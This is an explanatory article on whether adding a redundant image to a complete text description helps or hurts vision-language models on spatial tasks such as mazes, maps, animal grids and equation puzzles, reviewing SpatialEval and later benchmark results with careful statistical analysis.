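# Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models When an Image Repeats the Text

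## What does it mean for an image to repeat a text description?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. A user who wants help with a maze can give a VLM a picture of it, a text version (for instance, rows of characters in which # stands for a wall), or both. In tests, when the text already describes the maze completely, adding the picture rarely raises the share of correct answers and sometimes lowers it.

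Wang, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, built a test called SpatialEval to study this. Each problem has an image and a text, and the text alone is enough to answer the questions. They compare text-only (TQA), image-only (VQA) and image-plus-text (VTQA) inputs. The question is text in all three.

An image is redundant if it adds no information needed for the answer beyond what the accompanying text gives. A model may still have to do more work to get the answer from the image than from the text, or the reverse, and most of the difficulty in interpreting the tests comes from this difference.

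### How a model takes in an image

Many current VLMs share a basic three-part design, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for one family of openly released models. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A much smaller network, the merger, then compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring patch vectors into a single vector, called a visual token, which is the same length as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of text. The third part is the language backbone, the text model on which the VLM is built.

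Qwen3-VL's predecessor uses patches with a stride of 14 pixels, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so after merging, one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 400 visual tokens whatever it shows, so if it shows a maze, each square gets fewer tokens as the number of squares grows. In a maze of five by five squares, each square gets 16 visual tokens. In a maze of 40 by 40, four squares share one token.

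*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the Qwen2.5-VL models as putting the patch vectors into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The language model therefore processes one long sequence of text, then visual tokens, then more text. Each position can attend to earlier ones, but internal measurements are needed to determine how much the model uses the visual tokens.

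The visual tokens keep some of their geometry. Qwen3-VL gives each one separate position codes for height and width, so two tokens that lie one above the other share a horizontal coordinate even though many others stand between them in the sequence. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the later Qwen3.5. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the backbone. *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that the three VLMs it examines differ in encoder, connector and how they construct visual tokens. These differences alone may prevent a result from one VLM from carrying over to another.

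### One maze in three formats

Take a maze of five by five squares. As a text grid it looks like this, with # for a wall, S for the start, E for the exit and x for a square on the route between them:

```
#####
#Sxx#
###x#
#Exx#
#####
```

The question is how many turns the route from S to E takes. The answer is two, because the route runs right, turns down, then turns left.

| Format | What the model receives besides the question |
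|---|---|
| Text-only | The legend and the five lines of characters |
| Image-only | A picture of 25 coloured squares: black walls, a green start, a red exit and a blue route, with a legend for the colours |
| Image-plus-text | The picture, both legends and the five lines |

The colours come from SpatialEval's maze task, which also uses white for open squares off the route, though this maze has none. The legend is part of the information the model needs. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), which compares mazes given as images and as text, uses the same rules for both inputs but adds a sentence to the image version explaining that red-brown brick cells are walls and beige plank cells are floor. Without that sentence, a model could fail because it had to guess which cells were walls.

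On the page the text grid looks two-dimensional. The language model gets it as a single line: five characters, a newline, five more characters, and so on. If every character and every newline is one token, the square in row r and column c of a grid with n columns stands at position

(r − 1)(n + 1) + c.

The square to the right of a given square is therefore the next token, and the square directly below it comes n + 1 tokens later. In the small maze, S is token 8 and E is token 20, although E is only two squares below S. The mazes in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have 17 columns, so vertical neighbours are 18 tokens apart.

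That work, like *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a special vocabulary with one token per cell, so the distance is at least constant. Ordinary tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, don't guarantee this. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) points out that some merge neighbouring grid entries, so that an 8 followed by a 6 becomes the single token 86. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, found that OpenAI's tokenizer irregularly packs up to 32 unspaced dots into one token, so a model can't rely on a fixed step from one row to the next. Yet when asked which quarter of a grid held an X, models did better without spaces between the dots, probably because the packing left less to count and made the X stand out.

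Flattening a grid into text can make a puzzle much harder for a model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave GPT-4 puzzles as text grids, both in their original orientation and rotated by 90 degrees. On one type, which they call Fill, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 when the objects lay along the rows and 1 of 50 when they ran down the columns. When a separate program first listed the objects, the scores were 48 and 49. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its scores shouldn't be read as current. But rotation preserves the puzzle's information, so the drop from 46 to 1 has to come from the form in which GPT-4 received it. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in later models, which found hidden words most reliably when the words ran left to right and least reliably when they ran up a column.

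### Equal information, unequal work

In psychology, *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways a diagram and a text can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to draw from the explicit information in one is just as quick and easy to draw from the explicit information in the other.

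Larkin and Simon admitted that "easily" and "quickly" are imprecise, since both depend on which operations the solver has available. Their main example is search. In a list of sentences, a solver may have to go through many items to find the two or three that a rule needs. A diagram organizes information by location, so related items are often close together and the solver can look in one place. They also thought that people can make many inferences by eye with almost no effort. But a diagram doesn't help a solver who lacks the right procedures. Larkin and Simon wrote that physics students who haven't learned to draw inferences from diagrams will find them largely useless.

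The text and image versions of the small maze are informationally equivalent, because anyone with the legends could produce either version from the other. An image can be redundant without being equivalent if the text already contains everything needed to answer the questions. In SpatialEval's map task, the text lists directions between pairs of places, such as one shop lying southeast of another. The picture also shows distances, which nobody could recover from that list, but it is still redundant because the questions concern only directions and how many places lie in a given direction.

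Two texts that describe the same thing can also differ in how much the reader must work out. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) presents the same mazes either as character grids or as adjacency lists, which state outright which squares connect. With a list, the reader doesn't have to work out which square lies below which. So an image may have an advantage over a poor text format but not over a good one.

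Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, offer some evidence that an image can be easier for a model than text. They trained one model to transpose matrices (swap rows and columns) from text and a related model to do it from images. As the matrices grew from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20, accuracy from text fell from 92.7% to 0.8%, while accuracy from images was still 90.8% at the largest size. When they rendered the flattened string itself as an image, accuracy was lower than with either the plain text or the properly laid-out picture. This suggests that the layout helped, rather than the use of an image as such. The evidence isn't conclusive, as they acknowledge, because the two models also differ in how they process input and in what they learned earlier. Both models were also trained on the task, so in Larkin and Simon's terms they had a chance to acquire the right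 procedures, which an off-the-shelf VLM may lack. The models in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) first copied the maze image into a text grid and searched that, so the picture's layout saved no work in the search.

### What a second copy can add

Write A for the answer, T for the text and I for the image. The conditional entropy H(A|T) measures how much uncertainty about the answer remains, on average, for someone who has the text. If the text determines the answer, nothing remains, and H(A|T) = 0. Further evidence can't increase conditional entropy, which can't fall below zero either, so

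H(A|T,I) = H(A|T) = 0.

A perfect reasoner therefore answers equally well with or without the image. This holds even if the image is mismatched, meaning it shows a different problem, as long as the text contains enough information to answer the question.

We can conclude much less from the equation about real models, because their reasoning is limited. A model that has miscounted a row in the text might catch the mistake in the picture. The picture might also be easier to compute with, for example if the model can count turns by following a blue line. In both cases, accuracy can rise even though the image contains no new information. Whether it does depends on how the model responds when its readings of the text and the image disagree.

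Suppose, for example, that a question has two possible answers, and a model gets it right 80% of the time from the text and 60% of the time from the image. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that having one input doesn't make the model worse at reading the other.

| Reading of the text | Reading of the image | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 48% |
| right | wrong | 32% |
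| wrong | right | 12% |
| wrong | wrong | 8% |

The two readings disagree on 44% of the questions. A model that always follows the text scores 48 + 32 = 80%, the same as without the image. A model that picks at random whenever the readings disagree scores 48 + 22 = 70%, and one that always picks the correct reading in those cases scores 48 + 32 + 12 = 92%.

A model between these cases might follow the text in a fraction w of the disagreements, regardless of which reading is right. It then scores 60 + 20w%, which never exceeds 80%. To do better, it has to judge case by case which reading to trust. If it keeps the text's answer in 90% of the disagreements where the text is right, and switches to the image in half of those where the image is right, it scores 48 + 28.8 + 6 = 82.8%. This gain of 2.8 points is small for a fair amount of skill, because the model has far more chances to spoil a correct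 answer (32%) than to repair a wrong one (12%).

Mazes that are hard as text are probably often hard as pictures too, so assuming that the text and image readings fail independently overstates how much the image can help. If the image reading failed on every question where the text reading failed, it could not correct any of those errors, and the score would stay at 80% even if the model always chose the correct reading when there was one.

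A result of no gain needs a different explanation from a loss. If there is no gain, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have corrected some answers and spoiled equally many. Only a look at individual questions can distinguish these cases. A loss beyond sampling noise shows that the model did not ignore the image. Either the model chose badly between the readings, or (outside the toy case) the image interfered with how it read the text.

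### Which scores to compare

Papers on this subject report several differences between scores, and it is easy to take one for another.

The most important comparison here is between a VLM's performance with both image and text and the same VLM's performance with text alone. Only this comparison isolates the effect of adding an image, because the model, text and question stay fixed. But an image adds hundreds of tokens as well as content, so some experiments also test images of pure noise or of the wrong problem.

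A second comparison is between a VLM given image-plus-text and its language backbone given only the text. The two differ in training as well as input, because making a VLM usually involves training the backbone further. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team first trained only the merger and then all three parts together, on about two trillion further tokens of text and image data. The team claims that the flagship model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. Suppose a backbone scores 50% on a set of text mazes, and the VLM built on it scores 58% from text and 54% from image-plus-text. Compared with the backbone's score, the image seems to add 4 percentage points, but the extra training added 8 and the image took 4 away. In practice, most of the VLMs that Wang and colleagues could test without an image did better on text alone than their backbones did.

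Comparing image-only with text-only input tests the image as a replacement for the text. Within one VLM, the difference in scores shows which form the model handles better, and this is what people usually mean by a modality gap. It doesn't show how the model performs when given both. In the toy case, the model scores 20 percentage points lower with the image alone than with the text alone, yet adding the image to the text can lower the text-only score by 10 points, leave it unchanged or raise it by 12.

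## What happens when maze, map and grid questions are given as text, image or both?

The finding that a redundant image rarely helps comes largely from SpatialEval, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones. The scores show how well supported the finding was at first, but not what a VLM can do today.

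### The four tasks

Programs generate the pictures and texts for three of the four tasks, so the exact questions are unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. Each of these pictures comes with three questions.

A Spatial-Map picture shows place names, such as Unicorn Umbrellas and Gale Gifts, scattered over a white background. The text introduces the places one by one, giving the direction of each new place from one or two earlier ones. The questions are about what direction one place is from another, which place lies in a given direction, and how many places lie in a given direction.

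Maze-Nav uses larger mazes of the kind shown earlier, drawn as coloured squares and written as text grids. Both versions show the route from start to exit, so the model only has to count the right turns, count all the turns, and decide whether the exit lies directly below the start.

In Spatial-Grid, each cell of a five-by-five grid holds a cat, dog, elephant, giraffe or rabbit. The image version shows a picture of the animal in each cell, while the text version gives the animals' names in five rows, separated by vertical bars. The three questions are how many cells contain a certain animal, which animal is in the top-left corner, and which is in the second cell of the first row.

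Spatial-Real uses photographs from the Densely Captioned Images dataset, whose captions average more than 1,000 words. Wang and colleagues wrote the questions. One photograph shows cranes holding up an orange truck bed, and the question is how many cranes are involved.

### Models, prompt and number of questions

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen openly released VLMs and eight openly released language models, including the backbones of several of the VLMs. They also tested four proprietary VLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus), and tested GPT-4 on text alone. They averaged three runs for open models that used random sampling, but ran each proprietary model only once because of cost and limited access.

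The paper describes the questions as having four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. But its example question about the maze exit has only two options, yes and no, which raises the chance level for mazes above 25%.

Every question ends with the same instruction: give a short answer first, then explain the reasoning step by step. This prompt worked much better than ending with "Answer:", even though the models write from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't help to find it. On text grids, it raised the language model Vicuna-13B from 25% to 46%. The VLM LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, which uses that backbone, went from 26% to 48% with image-plus-text input. These changes are larger than almost any caused by the image. When Wang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.2 to 1, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B fell from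 59% to 46% with image-plus-text input. The effect of an image could therefore be different under another prompt or setting.

How large a difference must be to be meaningful depends partly on the number of questions. The *SpatialEval* dataset card lists 4,635 per format. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the text versions of two tasks, gives 1,500 questions for mazes and 1,500 for maps. The remaining 1,635 would be consistent with 1,500 questions about grids and 135 about photographs.

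If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,500, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. The 95% margin for the difference between two formats is about 3.6 points if errors in the two formats are unrelated. A model probably tends to fail on the same questions in both formats, which would make the margin smaller. But the 1,500 questions come from only 500 pictures. If a model always got the three questions about a picture all right or all wrong, the margin would grow to about 6.2 points. A difference of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak evidence, while a difference of 10 points is almost certainly real for that prompt.

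### How equivalent are the texts and pictures?

Wang and colleagues intended each text to contain everything a person needs to answer the question. The grid and maze texts do, but the map texts often don't.

In one map from the released *SpatialEval* data, Trail Hiking Gear is northwest of Nightingale Novelties, and K University is southwest of Nightingale Novelties. The question asks for the direction of Trail Hiking Gear from K University. Trail Hiking Gear must be further north, but both places are west of Nightingale Novelties, and none of the other relations settles which is further west. The correct answer is northeast, but northwest is also an option and fits the text equally well.

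The first 26 direction questions in the released data fall into these groups:

| What the text provides | Questions |
|---|---|
| The relation itself, or its reverse | 18 |
| Relations that give the answer when chained together | 1 |
| Too little to decide between two options | 2 |
| Too little to rule out any of the four options | 5 |

The picture is redundant for 19 of these 26 questions and necessary for the other 7. A perfect reasoner with only the text would have to guess on those 7, so its expected score would be about 82%. Because the sample is small, the share of questions in the full set that can't be decided from the text alone could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 46%. The sample also provides no direct evidence about the other two types of map question.

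Balachandran and colleagues say the direction questions are about pairs of places that the text doesn't relate directly, which would make chaining the main difficulty. In this sample, the direction questions need chaining only once. Some of the counting questions also need it. One example, from Wang and colleagues, is how many places lie southwest of Himalayan Hot Springs. The text puts two places there directly. The third, Unicorn Umbrellas, has to be inferred, because the text puts it southwest of Gale Gifts, which is southwest of the springs. In the picture, a reader can see all three at once.

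The gaps in the text also affect how we should read later scores. OpenAI's o1, the best model that Balachandran and colleagues tested on the text-only maps, reached 83.8%. They suggest that the task may be close to saturation, the point where a task is too easy to show differences between strong models. Missing information would also keep text-only scores well below 100%.

In the map questions, the text leaves out some of what the image shows, so adding the image should raise accuracy for a VLM that can read it. If accuracy doesn't rise, it can't be because the image only repeated the text.

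The text and the picture of a grid contain the same information, but the model can read the word "rabbit" in the text instead of having to recognize a rabbit. One of the three questions asks for the animal in the top-left corner, which is a simple lookup because that animal is the first word of the text grid. In mazes, the text makes the cells easy to identify but puts vertical neighbours far apart, while the picture keeps them together.

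The photographs and captions are the least equivalent pair. A photograph contains far more information than even a long caption. But the caption may be much easier to use, because the person who wrote it has already picked out the objects and put many of the relations between them into words.

### What happens when the image is removed?

To isolate the effect of the image, Wang and colleagues removed it from the image-plus-text input for six open VLMs that also accept text alone. They give numerical scores for grids and mazes but not for maps.

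On grids, five of the six VLMs did better without the picture. LLaVA-1.6-34B improved most, by 20.1 points, from 39.0% to 59.1%. Bunny-Phi-2-EVA improved by 8.2 points and Qwen-VL by 7.6. The table shows the four LLaVA models, for which language backbone scores are also available.

| VLM | Backbone, text-only | VLM, text-only | VLM, image-plus-text | Change from adding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
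| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58% | 59.1% | 39.0% | −20.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 62% | 73.1% | 58.8% | −14.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 46% | 58.1% | 47.8% | −10.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41% | 41.4% | 46.0% | +4.6 points |

Adding the image to the text lowered accuracy on grid questions by an average of 9.3 points across the six VLMs. Five models lost more than even the cautious margin of 6.2 points, while the sixth gained no more than that. This is strong evidence that a redundant image can reduce accuracy, at least for these models and this prompt. However, four of the six are LLaVA models with similar designs, so the six results aren't all independent.

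Comparing each VLM only with its backbone would hide much of this harm. With image-plus-text, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scores only about 3 points below its backbone's text score, because it beats the backbone by 11 points on text alone and then loses 14 when the image is added. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B beats its backbone by 12 points on text alone and loses 10 with the image, so the same comparison would suggest a small benefit.

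Wang and colleagues report "no definitive winner" between language-model backbones given text and VLMs given both image and text. The scores support this, but it doesn't mean that adding an image to a VLM's input makes no difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the VLMs' generally better text-only scores (CogVLM was the exception) that multimodal training improves the backbone's spatial reasoning. On grids, the improvement is large for two of the LLaVA models and about one point or less for the others. Even the large improvements may not come from images. Further training can also make a model better at following instructions or choosing from a list of options, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from better spatial reasoning.

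### Why the maze scores are hard to interpret

Five of the six VLMs also did better on mazes without the picture, but the average improvement was only 2.9 points, and the largest was 7.5 points, for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. These changes may have little to do with the models' ability to read mazes.

Wang and colleagues list 20 scores on the yes-or-no question of whether the exit lies directly below the start. The scores come from four language models given text and eight VLMs, each tested with the image alone and with both image and text. Nine of the scores lie between 33% and 36%, and the other eleven between 58% and 68%. None is near the 50% that random guessing would give.

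This pattern would make sense if some models give the same answer for every maze. If one of the two answers is correct for two thirds of the mazes, a model that always gives it scores 67% and a model that always gives the other scores 33%, whether or not it can read the maze. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each answer is correct, so this is an inference from the scores. But the clusters appear in every format, and many of the scores are exactly 33% or 67%.

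If this explanation is right, an image can change the maze score just by changing which answer a model prefers. A complete switch from one answer to the other moves the score on this question by about 33 points and the average over the three maze questions by 11. That is more than any of the six changes from removing the image.

The VLMs also did poorly on the two maze questions about counting turns. When given both image and text, all eight averaged less than 25% on these questions, which is worse than guessing. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B got 11% on each. Scores this far below chance suggest a systematic mistake, such as always counting too few turns, or answers that the scoring program couldn't match to an option.

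A program that guessed the number of turns and always gave the more common answer to the exit question would score about 39% overall. None of the eight VLMs beat that score in the image-plus-text format. Of the proprietary models, only GPT-4o beat it, with 41.0% from the image alone. Comparing input formats isn't very informative when the models can't do the task in any of them.

Balachandran and colleagues found that o1 and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that write out long reasoning before they answer, scored about 80% on the 10-by-10 mazes from text. The other models they compared scored between 40% and 50%.

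The results table also probably contains a copying error. For image-plus-text, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B have identical scores on all three maze questions and all three map questions, which is very unlikely for two different models. The InstructBLIP row is probably the wrong one, because a chart in the same paper shows 38.9% for that model on mazes while the table has 34%, and the chart and table agree for the LLaVA model. The error doesn't affect the comparison with and without a picture, because InstructBLIP isn't one of the six VLMs compared.

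### The four proprietary models

The proprietary models were much stronger on maps and grids, and all four have scores in all three formats. Their results are therefore the best evidence in SpatialEval of how a redundant image affects a model that can answer from the text alone.

| Task | Model | Text-only | Image-only | Image-plus-text | Change from adding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Claude 3 Opus | 61.9% | 34.8% | 60.6% | −1.3 |
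| Map | Gemini Pro 1.0 | 45.3% | 26.3% | 45.6% | +0.3 |
| Map | GPT-4o | 61.6% | 61.7% | 64.3% | +2.7 |
| Map | GPT-4V | 55.5% | 23.7% | 49.0% | −6.5 |
| Maze | Claude 3 Opus | 27.7% | 16.3% | 33.2% | +5.5 |
| Maze | Gemini Pro 1.0 | 22.3% | 21.9% | 20.3% | −2.0 |
| Maze | GPT-4o | 35.3% | 41.0% | 38.2% | +2.9 |
| Maze | GPT-4V | 32.1% | 26.3% | 33.3% | +1.2 |
| Grid | Claude 3 Opus | 95.7% | 45.5% | 88.8% | −6.9 |
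| Grid | Gemini Pro 1.0 | 62.0% | 51.2% | 68.7% | +6.7 |
| Grid | GPT-4o | 98.6% | 83.3% | 98.9% | +0.3 |
| Grid | GPT-4V | 92.3% | 66.8% | 92.4% | +0.1 |

The last column shows the change in percentage points from text-only to image-plus-text. Eight of the twelve changes are gains and four are losses, with a mean of +0.25 points. So these models as a group don't show the large losses that the open VLMs had on grids.

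Most of the twelve changes are too small to interpret. If each model answered all 1,500 questions per task, only four changes exceed the margin of 3.6 points: gains for Claude 3 Opus on mazes and Gemini Pro 1.0 on grids, and losses for GPT-4V on maps and Claude 3 Opus on grids. Under the more cautious assumption about questions that share a picture, the maze gain is also too small to interpret. That gain was already doubtful because Claude's maze scores are at or below chance, about 33%. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once, so we can't tell how much any of these scores would change if they repeated the test.

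A mean near zero can also result from real effects in opposite directions. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.7% of grid questions correctly from text and fewer than half from the picture. With both, it would have stayed near 95.7% if it had ignored the picture, but it fell to 88.8%. If Claude followed the picture in a fixed share of disagreements, as in the earlier toy case, that share would have to be about one in seven to produce 88.8%. The picture could also have lowered the score by disturbing how the model read the text.

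Gemini Pro 1.0, by contrast, scored 68.7% with both inputs, compared with 62.0% from text alone and 51.2% from the image alone. A model that always relies on the same input can't score higher with both than with either alone. Either Gemini used the better of its two readings more often than not, or the image helped it read the text. This is the clearest sign in SpatialEval that a redundant image can be useful.

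GPT-4o and GPT-4V show neither effect on grids. GPT-4o already scored 98.6% from text alone, so it had almost no room to improve, and we can't tell from the lack of gain whether it used the image.

The map results are more surprising because the text alone doesn't settle some of the questions. GPT-4o did equally well with text alone and with the picture alone, so it could evidently get some information from each, but it gained less than 3 points when given both. GPT-4V scored below chance with the picture alone, and adding the picture to the text lowered its score by 6.5 points. Apparently, either these models couldn't use the picture to fill in what the text lacked, or they gained on some questions and lost on others.

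### What happens when text is added to an image?

Wang and colleagues report that adding text to the image, by contrast, raised accuracy by an average of 7.0 points on the synthetic tasks. For the eight open VLMs with detailed scores, the gain was about 8 points on maps and 12 on grids, but there was no gain on mazes.

Much of the improvement on grids came from the easiest question, which asked for the animal in the top-left corner. A model given the text could answer it by copying the first word of the grid. The eight VLMs averaged 39% on this question with the picture alone and 61% with the text. CogVLM rose from 38% to 82%. On the question that required counting animals, the average rose only from 29% to 33%.

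On maps, the text raised the average score on direction questions from 27% to 42%. That is still low, because for most of the sampled questions the text states the relation asked about or its reverse. These VLMs often failed at a lookup, so their scores are little evidence of whether they could chain several relations.

The proprietary models usually gained more. On grids, Claude 3 Opus improved by 43.3 points when the text accompanied the image, and GPT-4V by 25.6. Wang and colleagues write that image-only input consistently does worse than either format with text, but GPT-4o's image-only score was the highest of its three on mazes and matched its text-only score on maps.

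Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that VLMs rely less on the image when the text is sufficient. The contrast between the effects of adding text and adding an image doesn't establish this by itself. Suppose a model scores 90% from text and 50% from an image, and gives the text-based answer in 95% of the cases where the two lead to different answers. With both inputs it scores 88%. Adding the text to the image raises the score by 38 points, while adding the image to the text lowers it by 2. This contrast comes partly from the model's preference for the text and partly from its much higher accuracy with text. A model that was equally accurate with either input would show no such contrast, however strongly it preferred the text.

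The contrast is largest for photographs. On Spatial-Real, adding the caption raised the average accuracy of six open VLMs by 30.0 points, from about 40% to 70%. Qwen-VL gained 40 points and CogAgent 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that VLMs translate images into something like language, but less well than a person would describe them. The result fits that idea, but it could also occur if the captions stated most of the answers. Text-only language models scored 72% to 88% on the same questions without seeing the photographs.

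This test is also much smaller. All sixteen scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 155, which suggests that Wang and colleagues used 155 questions, 20 more than the released dataset appears to contain. With so few questions, the margin of error for a difference between two scores is roughly 9 to 11 points, still far smaller than the 30-point gain.

The LLaVA models given both image and text did not consistently score higher or lower than their backbones given text. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B scored 9.0 points higher than its backbone, but LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B scored 1.3 points lower and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scored 3.9 points lower. Wang and colleagues give no text-only scores for the VLMs on this task, so it is unknown whether the photographs added anything to the captions.

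## Does the result hold for newer models and harder puzzles?

Recent models can still lose accuracy when an image accompanies text that already contains all the information needed, but few studies test this directly. Most replace the text with an image. One exception, *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives models the same number puzzles as text, as an image and as both.

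### Equation grids in all three formats

The puzzles, called CrossMath, work like a crossword with equations in place of words. A small one in the same style looks like this as text:

```
|  8 | + |  ? | = | 13 |
|  - |   |  × |   |    |
|  3 |   |  4 |   |    |
|  = |   |  = |   |    |
|  5 |   |  ? |   |    |
```

The missing number in the top row is 5, because 8 + 5 = 13. The one at the bottom is 5 × 4 = 20, which a solver can work out only after finding the 5. Xu and colleagues count these dependent steps as hops, so the first number takes one hop and the second takes two. The model has to list the missing numbers from top to bottom and left to right.

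The layout of a CrossMath puzzle shows which numbers belong to the same equation. As in a text maze, horizontal equations stay together in the sequence, while vertical ones are spread over several rows. The rest of the task is arithmetic, so CrossMath is a less purely spatial test than a maze or a map.

Xu and colleagues took more care than SpatialEval's creators to make the formats equivalent. They collected the pictures from a puzzle website and used the colour of each cell to determine its role. A VLM then read the contents of the cells, and a program placed them in the corresponding cells of a text table. After correcting common misreadings, such as a 1 read as an l, Xu and colleagues had people check all 250 test puzzles.

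The running text gives complete scores in all three formats for one model, Qwen3.5-Plus:

| Measure | Text-only | Image-only | Image-plus-text | Change from adding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with every number correct | 92.8% | 12.4% | 74.8% | −18.0 points |
| Average share of numbers correct | 97.3% | 35.7% | 85.2% | −12.1 points |

The model solved 232 of the 250 puzzles from text and 187 when it also had the picture, a difference of 18 percentage points. If errors in the two formats are unrelated, the 95% margin for that difference is about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The example command in *CrossMath*, the code Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) released with the paper, samples four answers per puzzle. If the scores are averages over four answers, the margin is smaller.

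The loss is larger than any that the four proprietary models had in SpatialEval. Part of the reason may be that the picture was much harder for this model than the text. In the earlier toy case, a model that follows the picture in a fixed share of disagreements loses that share of the gap between its text-only and image-only scores. For Claude 3 Opus on SpatialEval's grids, the share was about one in seven. At the same share, Qwen3.5-Plus would lose 11 points on whole puzzles, because its gap is 80 points. To lose the 18 points it did, it would have to follow the picture in about 22% of disagreements. The scores for individual numbers give a similar figure, 20%. Even a modest reliance on a badly read picture could therefore produce a loss of this size, though this doesn't prove that the model switches between two readings.

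Xu and colleagues report that adding the picture consistently lowered accuracy, but all the models they name in their results belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The newest, Qwen3.6-Plus, did best when given both text and picture, solving 79.6% of whole puzzles. Xu and colleagues describe its text-only accuracy as comparable to that of the other top models. If it was close to 92.8%, adding the picture lowered its accuracy by about 13 points, a somewhat smaller drop than for Qwen3.5-Plus.

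### Do longer puzzles rule out misreading?

Deeper puzzles were harder in every format. With the image alone, Qwen3.5-27B got 42.3% of one-hop numbers right but only 5.9% of those that took four hops or more. Xu and colleagues argue that misreading can't explain this decline, because the picture is equally hard to read however many steps the answer takes.

This argument is weak, because a longer chain requires reading more numbers from the picture. A one-hop answer needs two given numbers, while a four-hop answer needs at least five if each further step brings in a new one. If a model read each number correctly 65% of the time and never made an arithmetic mistake, it would get 42% (0.65²) of one-hop answers right and at most 12% (0.65⁵) of four-hop answers. Misreading alone could produce most of the decline.

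Their other evidence is better. Models made few mistakes when asked only to copy a puzzle picture into a text table, so they could apparently read the numbers, at least when copying was the only task.

Training also helped. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,000 puzzles given only as images, first on worked solutions and then by rewarding correct answers. This raised its image-only score from 3.2% to 50.4% of whole puzzles, so a lack of practice caused much of the original failure. Its text-only score also rose, from 44.0% to 76.4%, even though this training included no text puzzles, so some of what it learned must have been about solving the puzzles in general. The gap between the two scores narrowed from 40.8 points to 26.0.

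### Path puzzles where the image replaces the text

Other recent tests use harder spatial puzzles but don't show what a redundant image does. *SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 puzzles modelled on the video game *The Witness*. The solver draws one continuous line along the edges of a grid, from a start to an end, and the line can't cross itself. The grids have two to six cells on each side.

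The line has to obey up to seven kinds of rule. It must pass through every dot and avoid every gap, and triangles in a cell fix how many of that cell's edges it touches. The line also divides the grid into regions, and other rules concern what lies inside each one:

- Stones of different colours must be in different regions.
- Each star must share its region with exactly one other symbol of its colour.
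- A polyomino, a shape made of joined squares, must fit the region around it without being turned.
- A "ylop" subtracts its shape from what the polyominoes in its region require.

The model has to find a route in these puzzles, whereas in SpatialEval's mazes it only has to describe one that is already drawn. A step that satisfies one rule can also make another impossible to satisfy. Six human annotators worked on a sample of 100 puzzles, with three people per puzzle, and the majority solved 98 of them. The best model tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, solved 15.8% of the 500 test puzzles from text when the prompt included a worked example.

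Kaesberg and colleagues then gave o4-mini a screenshot in place of the text grid. This prompt had no worked example, so the fair comparison is with the text prompt that also lacked one. o4-mini solved 63 puzzles (12.6%) from text and 28 (5.6%) from the screenshot. This 7-point difference is larger than the margin of about 3.5 points, but not much larger than the effect of better instructions. Rewording the text prompt to stress the rules for drawing a valid line raised o4-mini's score by 5.2 points, from 15.8% to 21.0%.

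The required answer format also favours the text. A model has to give its path as a list of coordinates, which it can get from a text grid by counting symbols. With a screenshot, it has to work out where the coordinates fall on the picture. Kaesberg and colleagues found that invalid paths were a main cause of the poor image scores on easy puzzles. A model may have seen the right route in the picture but written it down incorrectly.

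A later version of the test removes this obstacle. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, turned the same puzzles into Spatial-Gym, in which the model draws the line one step at a time. At each step it receives the current state of the puzzle and a list of legal moves, and it only has to choose a direction. They compared three conditions on the 500 test puzzles:

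| Model | Input | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a text-only model | Text grid | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text grid | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Rendered image | 2.8% |

The first two scores differ by only two puzzles. Unlike some of the VLMs in SpatialEval, this VLM was no better than its text-only relative at solving the puzzles from text.

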